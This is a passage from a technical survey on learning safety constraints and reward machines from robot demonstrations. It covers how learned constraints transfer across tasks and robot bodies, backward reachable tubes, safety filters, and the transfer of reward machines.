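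The small grid has nine tiles and four moves, so this would take 36 demonstrators. Two routes were enough above because a tile could only be allowed or forbidden, whereas the result covers cost functions that assign any number to any move from any tile. (In a discounted problem, even 36 would leave potential shaping undetermined, because shaping changes the total cost of every policy by the same amount. That is harmless when only the reward changes, but not when the dynamics do.)

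Kim and colleagues consider exact recovery too ambitious and offer a weaker guarantee. They assume the training tasks and the new tasks are independent draws from the same distribution. With enough training tasks, an agent that uses the learned constraint then does almost as well as the demonstrators on average over new tasks. For T steps and a tolerance ε, its return falls short of theirs by at most 2εT, and its violations exceed theirs by at most 3εT plus a term for imperfect training.

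The number of tasks this requires grows with 1/ε² and with the logarithm of the number of candidate cost functions. For 1,000 candidates, a 5% risk of failure and ε = 0.1, the part of the proof that deals with returns alone requires about 530 tasks. Even with that many, the guarantee allows a shortfall of 0.2 per step, on a scale where rewards run from −1 to 1. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a rare task can still go badly. If one delivery in a thousand goes to the roof, forbidding the stairs barely affects the average.

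### Ten goals in one maze

The main test of the method used ten tasks. The simulated Ant had to cross a maze from the top left or bottom left to one of ten goals in the rightmost column. It could pass through walls, but each step inside one incurred a cost of 1. A planner chose waypoints on a ten-by-ten grid, and a trained controller moved the Ant. The constraint was a neural network. The reported results are averages over three random seeds.

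After one round of the algorithm, the agents matched the demonstrators' returns and violations on all ten tasks. With more rounds, the learned constraint came to resemble the true walls of the maze.

A constraint learned from only one of the tasks had spurious walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. The researchers also learned a separate constraint for each task and combined the ten by taking the average or the highest value in each cell, but neither method produced a usable map. The small grid suggests why. A constraint from the upper route forbids the bottom row, and one from the lower route forbids the top row, so taking the higher value closes every route. Averaging has a similar problem when there are many tasks, because a safe cell that only one demonstrator used may be forbidden by the other nine constraints. Taking the lowest value would give the right answer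 on the small grid, but Kim and colleagues don't report trying it.

The experiment shows quite convincingly that a constraint learned from one task doesn't carry over to the others. It is weaker evidence that a constraint learned from many tasks carries over to a new one, because the training data included demonstrations of all ten tasks. An accurate map of the walls would presumably also work for an eleventh goal in the same maze, but training on nine goals and testing on the tenth would have shown whether nine are enough to produce such a map. Glazer and colleagues similarly tested their common-sense rewards on a task missing from the training set.

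The joint constraint was also learned from more data than the single-task one. The amount of data probably matters less than its variety, since repeating one route doesn't show that any new cells are allowed.

*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) adapts the method to train safety filters, which change a controller's actions only when they would be unsafe. The learner compares the demonstrations with what a known controller would have done. Yang and Sibai warn that if the demonstrator departs from that controller for reasons other than safety, the learner also forbids the safe states the demonstrator skips. They describe how to extend their method to several tasks but test only the single-task version.

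### Preferring few constraints or simple ones

If only one task is available, the learner needs another reason to forbid only the centre tile rather than both the centre tile and the bottom row. Liu and colleagues distinguish a minimal constraint, which forbids only what it must to explain the demonstrations, from a pessimistic one, which treats everything outside the demonstrations as unsafe. Scobee and Sastry aim for something close to a minimal constraint by adding one prohibition at a time. Their algorithm always forbids the state, action or feature that removes the most probability from routes nobody demonstrated. It stops when the next prohibition would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and predicted behaviour by less than a chosen amount.

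On the small grid with one demonstration, this divergence falls from 2.6 to 0.7 when the learner forbids the centre, and from 0.7 to 0 when it also forbids a tile in the bottom row. With a stopping threshold of 1, the learner would correctly forbid only the centre, but with the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry found to work well on their nine-by-nine grid, it would wrongly forbid the bottom-row tile too. With one demonstration on each side, the divergence is already 0 after the first step, so the threshold hardly matters.

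In their experiments too, the share of false constraints fell as they added demonstrations or raised the threshold. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the algorithm fitted the data closely but picked many false constraints. They also analysed recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm found the obstacle but missed some of its squares, and it forbade three free squares.

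A preference for few constraints can also miss real ones. On the nine-by-nine grid, one diagonal move was forbidden, but it was so useless for the task that the algorithm could explain its absence from the demonstrations without a constraint, and so did not infer one. A later task that needed that move would have been unsafe, as in the example of the printout across the wet floor.

Another option is to restrict the form of the constraint. In experiments with the Ant, Kim and colleagues allowed only constraints that were linear in its position or in its speed. The true rules had that form, and the algorithm recovered them almost exactly from one task. A linear constraint can't forbid everything around a demonstrated route, so the algorithm couldn't learn the over-conservative solution. But a linear constraint also can't describe a maze, so this approach requires knowing roughly what form the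 rule takes in advance.

Chou and colleagues use stricter reasoning. If a route obeys all the known rules and would have scored better than the demonstrated one on the task's objective, at least one of its cells must be unsafe. Their algorithm samples many such routes, from several tasks if possible, and looks for a set of unsafe cells that includes at least one from each route and none that the demonstrations visited. On the small grid, only the direct route is better than the demonstrated one. Its start and end are safe, so the centre must be unsafe. The argument doesn't apply to the bottom row, because going that way would have been no better. When a better route crosses several unvisited cells, however, this reasoning alone can't identify which of them are unsafe.

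*Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) handles such cases by keeping every constraint of an assumed form that fits the demonstrations. It marks a state as safe or unsafe only if all of these constraints agree. On the small grid, the top row would be safe, the centre unsafe and the bottom row undecided. This reflects the evidence better than forbidding the bottom row, but a robot delivering a parcel to the bottom right corner would still have to decide whether to risk entering that row.

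### Simulating what would have paid

Chou's argument needs a model of the dynamics to find the more efficient routes. Zhang and colleagues learn this model from safe demonstrations alone, then train a neural network to represent the constraint by combining two kinds of evidence.

The demonstrated steps themselves are one source of evidence about the constraint. If the demonstrator is optimal, any small change to its behaviour that would earn more reward must break a constraint. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions express this as a balance between the gradients of the reward and the constraint. The method penalises a learned cost that violates this balance or marks demonstrated steps as unsafe. It also discourages costs far below the threshold on those steps, which would place the demonstrations deep inside the safe region.

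The other kind of evidence comes from simulated alternatives, which the researchers call counterfactuals. The algorithm takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, generates 64 random variations of the actions, and simulates the results. It keeps a variation if it gets more reward than the original actions, including an estimate of future reward, and then raises the average learned cost along it. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the demonstrator is optimal and the learned models are exact, every kept variation breaks the rule at some step, but not necessarily at every step, so training may also raise the cost of some safe states. In five tasks with simulated robots, at least 92% of the kept variations contained a violation, but on one robot only 75% of the states in them were unsafe.

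To find out what each kind of evidence contributes, the researchers trained constraints with one kind or both. They then measured how much each constraint would allow of a large set of recordings that included unsafe behaviour.

| Robot and rule | Truly allowed | Simulated alternatives only | Optimality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
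| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
| Half-Cheetah, no-go area | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, speed limit | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

With simulated alternatives alone, the constraint forbade everything. On average, it still gave a truly unsafe state a higher cost than a safe one 78% of the time, slightly more often than the full method, but it put the boundary between allowed and forbidden states in the wrong place. The Half-Cheetah trained under this constraint committed no violations and had a return of −3, whereas under the full method it had a return of 2,338 and spent 54 of 1,000 steps in the forbidden area. With optimality alone, the constraint usually allowed too much, because optimality gives little information about states away from the demonstrations.

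The combination came closest to the truth on average, but it was still too strict on all five robots. In the maze, its forbidden regions overlapped best with the true ones. That result can't show whether the method forbids too much, because the researchers fixed the size of the region in advance by counting the 15% of positions with the highest costs as forbidden for each method.

They also kept the original reward in all their tests, so we don't know how well these constraints transfer to new tasks. The reasoning behind the simulated alternatives is promising, because an alternative counts as evidence of a rule only if it has a higher reward. On the small grid, this gives no reason to forbid the bottom row. But a neural network also assigns costs to places that neither the demonstrations nor the simulations reached, and a new task may take the agent through them.

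### Choosing the next demonstration

If the learner can still ask for demonstrations, it makes sense to ask for the most informative ones. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) proposes an algorithm that picks a point where information about the constraint would be most valuable, then chooses a start and a goal so that the demonstrator's best route is likely to touch the boundary of the forbidden region there. In such a demonstration the constraint limits the route, as Kim's first result requires, and the demonstrator doesn't repeat routes the learner has already seen. Villin and colleagues choose dynamics in a similar way when learning rewards. On the small grid, the learner could ask for a trip from the middle of the top row to the middle of the bottom row. The detour would confirm that the centre is off limits and, whichever side the demonstrator took,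 show that the tile at the end of the trip is allowed.

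## Can a constraint learned on one robot be used by another?

Learning a constraint from enough tasks can keep it from forbidding too much, but it may still suit only the robot that gave the demonstrations. A lorry starts braking for a wall much earlier than a sports car, even if both drivers follow the same rule about not hitting it. A learner given only the path each vehicle took will infer a different boundary for each. Early experiments suggested that learned constraints carry over to new robot bodies fairly easily, but those experiments mostly tested the easier kind of transfer.

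### From an ant to a point

The first claim that a learned constraint works on a different robot comes from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, by Malik, Anwar and colleagues. Their simulated Ant earns reward for covering distance in any direction, and walking backward is easier for it than walking forward. A hidden rule forbids every position with x below −3, so the demonstrator walks forward. The algorithm uses 45 recorded runs to train a network that gives each state-action pair a value between 0 and 1, where 1 means allowed. An extra term in the objective pushes the values toward 1 so that the network forbids as little as possible.

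The group then held the learned constraint fixed and trained the two new agents (the Ant with two disabled legs and the point robot) under it, using five random seeds for each. About 40% of the circle that earns the point robot the most reward lies in the forbidden region, so the robot could have earned considerably more by breaking the rule. Both agents did as well as demonstrators that were given the rule.

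Two baseline methods failed this test. One was a plain classifier that separated the demonstrator's steps from an unconstrained agent's. The other used adversarial imitation to learn a penalty on top of the known task reward. This second method had matched the main method on the original Ant. On the new bodies, agents trained with either baseline never entered the forbidden region but earned less reward than an agent with no constraint, so both baselines were apparently too conservative. The point robot's circle passes through many places that an Ant walking forward would never reach, which probably made this worse.

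For the point robot, the researchers couldn't reuse the original network, because most of the 113 numbers that describe the Ant's state concern its own body. They trained a second network on the Ant's x and y coordinates alone. The designers had thus already decided that the rule was about position, which is a large part of the answer. The comparison also had no reward from ordinary IRL, so it can't show that constraints transfer to new bodies better than rewards do. (REDS, a learned reward, also moved from one robot arm to another.)

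On the same two tests, the method in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* did slightly better than Malik's. Two other constraint learners did far worse, with lower rewards and more violations. All four methods stored the rule as a constraint, so doing that is not enough to ensure transfer.

### Reasoning from cheaper routes

Chou and colleagues had earlier said that their method generalises across dynamics, but in a different sense. Their algorithm infers unsafe cells from trajectories that score better on the task objective than the demonstrated one and that the robot's dynamics and control limits allow. To find these trajectories, it treats each trajectory as a point in a large space. It picks a random direction, moves the point a random distance without leaving the set of better-scoring trajectories, and repeats.

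Solving an integer program then gives a set of unsafe cells consistent with both the demonstrations and the more efficient trajectories. A five-by-five grid has about 33.5 million possible unsafe regions. Four demonstrations alone leave 256 of them, and adding the more efficient trajectories leaves three. Nothing can distinguish those three, because no task has a more efficient route that passes through only one of the two uncertain cells.

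The experiments used three systems: a point that moves wherever its controls push it, a point with momentum, and a car that drives at constant speed and can only steer. Each system had its own demonstrations, and the algorithm started from scratch on each. The results show that the method works under several kinds of dynamics, but they don't show whether a region learned on one system suits another, because no system used another's region.

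Part of what the algorithm learns is nevertheless a good candidate for transfer. To find cells that are certainly unsafe, it sets one cell at a time to safe and checks whether the program still has a solution. If there is none, the cell must be unsafe. The true unsafe region is itself one of the solutions, provided that it lines up with the grid and the algorithm records every cell that a cheaper trajectory crosses. So a cell that is unsafe in every solution is truly unsafe, whichever robot gave the demonstrations. (The experiments did not enforce the second condition, and the car's list of certain cells included a cluster of safe ones.)

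However, the list is short. Chou and colleagues prove that if the robot moves at most Δx in one time step, only states within Δx of the region's edge can be identified with certainty. A robot with longer steps could jump over the thin shell these states form. The list is also shorter for less manoeuvrable robots, because there are fewer alternative trajectories to learn from.

### What safe demonstrations can't distinguish

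In control theory, the failure set contains the states in which something has already gone wrong, such as a car touching a tree. The backward reachable tube contains these states and also those from which a collision can no longer be ruled out, because the car is too close and moving too fast. Two cars of the same size and shape share a failure set, but if their brakes or steering differ, they have different tubes.

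Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that safe demonstrations can't show which of the two sets a demonstrator was avoiding. Their lemma compares two problems with the same objective P:

maximise P(π) without ever entering F,

maximise P(π) without ever entering BRT(F),

where F is the failure set and BRT(F) its tube. Both problems have the same solutions. A policy that never enters F can't enter the tube either, because from there it would end up in F. Conversely, a policy that stays out of the tube stays out of F, because F is part of the tube.

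The lemma leaves open which set an algorithm will pick. The theorem answers this for an idealised version of Kim's method with one task. The learner starts with no constraint and trains an agent that acts somewhat randomly, so the agent visits every state now and then. It then fits the best possible classifier between the agent's states and the demonstrator's, which is

c(s) = log( ρ_agent(s) / ρ_demonstrator(s) ),

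where ρ measures how often each of them visits state s. The demonstrator never enters the tube, so the cost there is infinite. If the demonstrator is also somewhat random and visits every state outside the tube at least occasionally, the cost everywhere else is finite. The states with infinite cost are then exactly the tube.

Demonstrations of many tasks keep such a classifier from forbidding safe states that a single demonstrator never visited, but they don't shrink the tube. The result also depends on the learner treating every unvisited state as unsafe. An algorithm that looks for the smallest constraint that explains the demonstrations, such as Scobee and Sastry's, may not return the tube. It might return the tree, or only a ring of cells around the trunk, since a car can't reach the middle without crossing the ring.

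The proof also assumes that failure is certain from inside the tube. But the tube is defined for worst-case disturbances, such as the strongest adverse wind. When disturbances are milder, a demonstrator could enter the tube without failing, and the learned set would then be somewhat smaller than the tube.

### Two cars and one obstacle

To test the theory, Qadri and colleagues simulated two cars that had to drive past a circular obstacle with a radius of 1. The agile car's controls could change its speed and turning rate by up to ±1.5, and the other car's by up to ±0.7. The cars were otherwise identical. Both had a basic forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance could push them by up to 0.6 along each axis.

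With these numbers, the agile car can reverse at 0.9, which is fast enough to back away from the obstacle against the strongest push along an axis. The other car can reverse at only 0.1, so if it faces the obstacle when the push is strongest, it drifts forward at 0.5 unless it can turn in time. The other car's tube is therefore larger.

For each car, the researchers collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals and ran Kim's method on them. They also computed the true tubes with a standard solver on a grid of eight million cells. The learned constraints resembled the tubes: the agile car's constraint was close to the obstacle itself, while the less agile car's was clearly larger. The accuracy figures are averages over three random seeds. The researchers attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that too few demonstrations covered.

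This is good evidence that the learned constraint depends on the car. But neither car drove under the other's constraint, so the predictions about transfer are untested.

### Braking for a wall

Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and a lorry at 2.5 m/s², and both are heading straight for a wall. A vehicle with speed v and deceleration a needs v²/(2a) metres to stop, so at 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres and the lorry needs 20. A constraint learned from the car forbids being less than v²/10 metres from the wall, and one learned from the lorry forbids being less than v²/5 metres from it.

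If the car uses the lorry's constraint, it has to stay 20 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, although 10 metres would be enough. At any distance, it can drive at no more than 71% of the highest speed from which it could still stop. This is safe but too conservative, and it can make a task impossible. If the car starts 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, it already violates the constraint, so no policy can satisfy it.

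A lorry given the car's constraint will behave exactly as it would under its own, provided it plans ahead with its own brakes. The car's constraint alone allows the lorry to be 10 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, which is too close for it to stop. But to keep satisfying the constraint as it slows from that speed, the lorry has to start braking at least 20 metres from the wall. If it brakes fully from 20 metres, it is v²/5 metres from the wall when its speed is v, which is always at least as far away as the constraint requires. If it starts braking any later, it violates the constraint before it stops.

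Qadri and colleagues reach the same conclusion for two of the three directions they consider. They find transfer from a very agile robot to a less agile one harmless, and transfer from a less agile robot to a more agile one over-conservative. They also expect over-conservative behaviour when a moderately agile robot's constraint is transferred to one that isn't agile, as with the car and the lorry. This doesn't follow from their argument, because they show only that the region the target robot ends up avoiding contains that robot's own tube, and the two may be identical.

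In fact, they are identical whenever the source's tube lies inside the target's. A robot that is outside its own tube can stay outside it for ever, and while it does so it is also outside the smaller tube of the source. The learned constraint therefore takes away none of its safe options. (The bound that Yue and colleagues prove for similar dynamics doesn't distinguish the two directions, because the angle in it is the same both ways.)

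| Learned from | Used by | Forbids distances below, at 10 m/s | Vehicle needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | Car | 20 m | 10 m | Safe, but too cautious |
| Car | Lorry that plans ahead | 10 m | 20 m | Same as with its own constraint |
| Car | Lorry that only checks its present state | 10 m | 20 m | Hits the wall at about 7 m/s |

The last row shows how transfer can fail in the harmless direction. A constraint learned on a more agile robot is safe only if the new robot trains or plans with its own dynamics, because a less agile robot that waits until the boundary to brake will brake too late.

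Many pairs of robots fit neither pattern. One may brake better while the other turns better, so neither tube contains the other, and the learned constraint is too cautious in some states and harmless in others. If both robots have the same failure set and the learned constraint covers all of it, the worst outcome for a robot that plans ahead is too much caution, or no permitted policy at all. Learned rewards don't limit errors in this way. In the earlier example, the reward had encoded the wiring of the two buttons, and the robot went to the wrong place.

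This protection disappears if the failure set changes too. Suppose a robot 40 centimetres wide provides the demonstrations, and the constraint refers to the position of its centre. The learned boundary will lie 20 centimetres from the wall. A robot 80 centimetres wide would hit the wall before its centre reached that boundary, however well it planned. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) argues on similar grounds that robots may share what they learn about how scenes change, but must not share stopping distances, footprints, joint limits or the slopes they can climb.

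### Why the Ant's constraint carried over

Malik's results fit this theory quite well. An Ant with two disabled legs is less agile than a healthy one, so the transfer was probably in the harmless direction. The new agent also trained with its own dynamics. An Ant walks slowly enough to stop almost at once, so its tube extends only slightly beyond the forbidden region. Qadri and colleagues point out that researchers often test constraint learning on agile systems like this, which hides the difference between the tube and the forbidden region.

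For the point robot, the choice of inputs to the constraint also mattered. Suppose the car's constraint can depend only on its distance from the wall and not on its speed. If the car sometimes creeps up to the wall, it visits every distance, so the learner forbids only the wall itself. The same is true of the lorry, so the difference between their brakes doesn't affect the constraint. But if the car only drives at 10 m/s, it never comes within 10 metres of the wall, and a constraint on distance alone would still forbid that margin.

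The test was also not very sensitive to errors. A learned boundary at −2.5 instead of −3 would have shrunk the permitted part of the point robot's circle only from 60% to 58%. Errors of that size are quite plausible, even without a change of robot. Zhang and colleagues estimated the same boundary for an Ant, with the learner already knowing that the rule had the form "x must not fall below some number". Their own method put the number at −2.05, which forbids almost a whole unit of safe ground, and a competing method put it at −3.99, which permits almost a whole unit of forbidden ground. They link their own error to the Ant's demonstrations, which were further from optimal than those of the other robots. On the Half-Cheetah, where the true value was again −3, their method found −2.98.

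### Safety filters from demonstrations

The tube is actually the more useful set for a robot that keeps its own constraint. If a robot is outside its tube, it can always stay safe, and a policy search wastes no time on states from which failure is certain. Yang and Sibai use this in their safety filters, which are based on control barrier functions. Such a function B gives each state a number, which is at least zero in the region where the robot should stay. At every moment, the filter chooses the control closest to the one the robot's ordinary controller wants, subject to

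dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0,

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the region B may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all.

Training B requires examples of safe and unsafe states, which are often hard to label by hand. Yang and Sibai learn a constraint from demonstrations and use it to label simulated states, relying on Qadri's theorem to interpret the constraint as the robot's tube. They compare the resulting filters with filters trained on the true labels.

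| Simulated system | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, learned labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0% | 0% | 80.6% | 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 77.2% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones except on the quadrotor. Part of the quadrotor's gap comes from a training shortcut that searches a coarse grid of controls. Without the shortcut, its collision rate fell to 9.3%. The point robot can stop instantly, so its tube is the same as the obstacle, and the learned constraint identified the obstacle correctly.

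Yang and Sibai didn't move a filter from one system to another, and such a filter would be harder to move than a constraint. Its labels describe the source's tube, and its condition on dB/dt works only if the robot has a control that satisfies it. In the braking example, the filter requires a deceleration of 5 m/s² at the boundary of the car's region. The lorry can brake at only half that rate, so none of its controls satisfies the condition.

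### Inputs that leave out the robot

Qadri and colleagues suggest two remedies but test neither. One is to learn the constraint from features that don't depend on the dynamics, as IRL researchers often do for rewards. They add that the new robot must be able to match the demonstrator's behaviour, as measured by those features.

The point robot's position-only constraint is an early example. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) tests transfer more directly. Its learner infers a cost function while training a simulated Point agent, and the function uses no inputs that describe the agent itself. The researchers then fixed this cost function and used it to train Doggo, a four-legged robot, from scratch. On a goal-reaching task, Doggo's average return was 1.20 with the learned cost and 1.45 with the true cost. Its total cost was 37.3 with the learned cost and 40.9 with the true cost,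 and the limit was 40. These differences may not mean much, because there were only three random seeds and results varied a good deal between them.

This learner had feedback on behaviour instead of demonstrations, which probably made its task easier because feedback can point directly to violations, which safe demonstrations never contain. The result shows that a cost function without inputs from the robot's body can work on a robot with a very different body. It is harder to say whether safe demonstrations are enough to learn such a function.

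A constraint may also depend on the robot even when the feature it uses describes the surroundings correctly. In another experiment by Chou and colleagues, a robot crosses hilly ground and slips if the slope is 0.05 or more. Given a map of the slopes, their algorithm recovered this limit exactly from one demonstration. The map is valid for any robot on that hill, but the limit depends on the robot's grip, so a robot with worn tyres needs a lower one.

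### Combining constraints from several robots

The other proposal is to learn one constraint from each of several robots and forbid only the states that every one of those constraints forbids. Each robot's tube contains the failure set, so the intersection of the tubes contains it too. The more varied the robots, the closer the intersection should be to the failure set alone.

In the braking example, however, the intersection of the two tubes is the car's tube. The lorry adds nothing because it brakes worse than the car, and only braking matters here. Intersection helps when robots have different strengths, such as when one brakes well and another steers well. Even then, a state stays forbidden if no source robot could have escaped from it, although a better robot might.

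Intersecting the learned constraints leaves fewer safe states wrongly forbidden but more unsafe states wrongly permitted. Suppose five learners make independent mistakes, and each wrongly forbids 20% of the safe states and wrongly permits 5% of the unsafe ones. The intersection forbids only 0.03% of the safe states, but it permits 23% of the unsafe ones, because it permits any state that at least one learner permits. So although intersecting accurate constraints would correct for the robots' limits, doing this with rough constraints could be dangerous.

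In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) train a single safety filter on several simulated two-armed robots. The filter receives the position and velocity of each link of the robot's body and its distances to nearby objects, so it can learn a different tube for each body instead of one constraint for all. The designers supply the failure set, which is contact with an obstacle, so the filter learns only the part that depends on the robot.

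In each test, the filter was trained on four robots and used on a fifth. The ordinary planner had no information about the obstacle, which always blocked its path.

| Robot left out of training | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter |
|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 44.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 48.4% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 60.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 56.0% |

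On average, collisions fell from 64.1% to 39.8% on the robots used for training and to 49.8% on new robots, so a bit more than half of the benefit transferred. Filters trained on just one robot reduced collisions to 37.6% on that robot but only to 54.4% on the other four, so somewhat over a third of the benefit transferred. Training on a variety of robots seems to help transfer, much as training on a variety of tasks did for Kim's constraints.

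These filters are still far from safe. Robots they weren't trained on collided in about half of the runs, and on the Piper, results were worse with the filter than without it. The experiments were all in simulation, and the fifth robot may have appeared in the training data of the pretrained model that processes the camera images.

### Keeping the rule and the body apart

Another option is to transfer only the rule and take everything about the body from a model of the new robot. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a 2026 survey, supports this division by suggesting that general priorities, such as avoiding people or treating fragile objects carefully, may transfer more readily than physical constraints. Position limits have to be worked out again for the new robot's shape, sensors and load, and contact limits depend even more on the particular gripper.

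*Beyond the End-Effector* (2026) follows this approach for tasks in which a robot uses its whole arm. A policy learned from human demonstrations proposes where the arm should touch things, and an optimiser turns the proposal into joint movements. The constraints, such as keeping a cup upright above a sink, come from a written task description. Adding the upright-cup constraint to the sink constraint left the success rate at seven out of ten.

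The researchers moved from an xArm to a Franka FR3 by changing only the robot model in the optimiser. The Franka succeeded in 75% of runs without constraints and 68% with them. With constraints, it did worse than the xArm mostly because it opened a coffee machine in only four of ten runs. Its thicker links had trouble fitting through the machine's slim handle.

Using one robot's constraints on another looks easier when the arms are similar. *FeasibleCap* (2026) guides people while they record demonstrations, so that they make only movements that a chosen robot could carry out. A physical Realman RM75 arm successfully replayed seven of ten demonstrations when the guidance used the limits of a Franka Panda, and eight of ten when it used the RM75's own limits. A difference of one run in ten is too small to conclude much from. Both arms have seven joints and can reach much the same space. Their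 limits came from robot models, so no algorithm had to infer them from the demonstrations.

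## Do reward machines carry over to new tasks and layouts?

A reward machine is defined over labels instead of positions, so it separates a task from the place where an agent carries it out, much as a well-chosen constraint separates a rule from a robot's body. Researchers who say reward machines transfer well may mean that the machine still describes the task correctly in a new layout, that it helps an agent learn a related task faster, or that the agent can reuse policies it learned for single stages of the task. *RLAF* (2025), for example, predicts efficient learning in larger environments "with the same subgoal logic", which is a claim about learning speed that assumes the machine still describes the task correctly.

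A person may write a reward machine by hand, an agent may infer it from the rewards it collects while exploring, or an algorithm may build it from demonstrations. Only a machine built from demonstrations is a direct alternative to a reward learned by IRL.

### What survives a change to the coffee task

The hand-written reward machine for the coffee task has two working states, u₀ (no coffee yet) and u₁ (coffee in hand). An agent can learn a separate value function for each state. The value function qᵤ(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a at position s while the machine is in state u, then acts as well as possible. Toro Icarte and colleagues' algorithm updates both functions after every step, whichever state the machine is in. So a robot that enters the office without coffee earns no reward but still learns how to get to the office.

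If the company moves to a new floor, the reward machine still applies as long as the labels are right. But both value functions describe the old floor, so the robot has to learn its routes again. After a smaller change, the robot can keep more of what it learned.

| Change | Value function for u₀ | Value function for u₁ |
|---|---|---|
| New floor plan | Relearn | Relearn |
| Only the coffee machine moves | Relearn | Still exact |
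| Same floor, but the robot fetches tea instead of coffee | Relearn | Still exact |
| Same floor, but the robot delivers to the mail room instead of the office | Values wrong, route still right | Relearn |

In each of the last two rows, one transition of the reward machine changes. Fetching tea instead of coffee changes the transition from u₀ to u₁, but the task is the same once the robot has the drink. Delivering to the mail room changes the transition out of u₁, which also affects the values at u₀, because the value of fetching coffee includes the delivery that follows.

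Suppose γ = 0.9, the robot is two steps from the coffee and the office is four steps beyond it. The value at the start is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If the destination is instead the mail room, ten steps beyond the coffee, the value is 0.9¹¹, or 0.31. All the values in u₀ shrink by the same factor, so the old route to the coffee is still the best one. With two coffee machines, the old route might not be the best, because the machine near the office may be far from the mail room.

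*Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) proves a general rule that covers the tea example. Two reward machine states are equivalent if every sequence of labels produces the same rewards from either state. In the same environment, equivalent states have the same optimal value function, even if they belong to different reward machines. The theorem doesn't cover the moved coffee machine, because the environment has changed. In that case, the value function for u₁ remains correct because the label *coffee* has no effect on the reward machine in that state.

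### Learned machines that fit only one building

A hand-written machine is still correct on a new floor because its author understood the task, but a learned machine may not be. In Xu's method, the agent starts with a guess at the machine and explores. Whenever the rewards in an episode contradict the guess, the algorithm stores that episode, and from time to time it infers a new machine that fits all the stored episodes. The basic version always looks for the smallest such machine.

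Xu and colleagues prove that this version eventually finds a machine that agrees with the true one on every label sequence that can occur in the environment. The proof requires episodes of more than 10³² steps for an office with 108 cells, though 1,000 steps were enough in the experiments. The guarantee does not cover sequences that are impossible in the source environment but possible elsewhere. In one of their tests, a car had to stop at crossings on ordinary roads and keep going on priority roads. A typical run inferred a machine that differed from the true one, but only on label sequences that no drive on that map could produce.

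Such a difference could matter on a new map. Suppose the only way into the office leads past the coffee machine, so the robot always has coffee when it arrives. A reward machine with one working state, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot enters the office, then fits every episode and is smaller than the true reward machine. In a building with a second door that doesn't lead past the coffee machine, it would reward the robot for arriving without coffee.

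*Disentangled Planning and Control in Vision Based Robotics via Reward Machines* (Camacho, Varley and colleagues, 2020) builds a reward machine from demonstrations. The method starts with hand-written detectors for facts such as "the gripper is holding the red block". Every combination of facts that occurs in the demonstrations becomes a node in a graph, and the algorithm links two nodes if one directly follows the other in some demonstration. The resulting machine gives a reward of 1 when the task is complete. It also uses potential-based shaping to guide the agent along the way, where a node d links from the goal has potential γᵈ.

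A simulated robot arm used these machines for two tasks: stacking two red blocks, and putting three coloured blocks on their own plates. The blocks started in random places in every episode. The machine could cope with this because the detectors report which block is on which plate and not where the blocks started. It therefore describes the task for new arrangements of the same objects, but much of the credit belongs to the people who wrote the detectors. The group didn't try a machine on a different task. (Detectors also make mistakes, the subject of *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), and the graph can pick up an accidental order from the demonstrations, which always placed the red block first, then the green and then the blue.)

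### Does having the machine speed up learning?

Camacho's group compared four versions of DQN, a standard algorithm that learns a value function with a neural network. All four could use demonstrations during training. The plain version received a reward only for finishing the task. The other three received the reward machine's shaped rewards, its current state as an extra input, or both.

The agent needed about 1,500 training batches to reach an acceptable success rate with the shaped rewards alone, but about 200 when it also had the machine state. The state alone was enough for stacking, which takes two moves, but didn't help with the plates, which take six. The results are averages over ten experiments.

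Knowing the machine state helped because, without it, the network confused when to pick up a block with when to put one down. The camera images contained the necessary information, and the same type of network easily learned to recognise the machine states when trained to do only that. The reward machine therefore helped the agent learn a single task, but this doesn't show that it would help with the next one.

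*Contextual Pre-planning on Reward Machine Abstractions for Enhanced Transfer* (Azran, Danesh and colleagues, 2023) does test new tasks. The researchers supply a generator that produces a correct machine for each task, so the agent neither learns a machine nor carries one over. All the machines use the same labels. The agent plans a path through the machine as though each transition were a single action, and its network receives the labels to make true next. It also earns shaped rewards for progress through the machine. The trained network carries over to new tasks. If it has learned to respond to an instruction such as "make *passenger aboard* true", it can follow the same instruction when it comes up in a new machine.

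The experiments used six-by-six grids. Agents trained on one set of tasks and then continued training on a different set, with five runs for each setting. The group measured transfer in three ways. The *jumpstart*, a zero-shot measure, is the agent's return on the new tasks before any further training. The *time to threshold*, a few-shot measure, is the share of further training the agent needs to reach a given return, averaged over many thresholds. The *transfer ratio* compares the reward the agent collects while training on the new tasks with the reward collected by the same kind of agent starting from scratch. It is positive if the earlier training helped.

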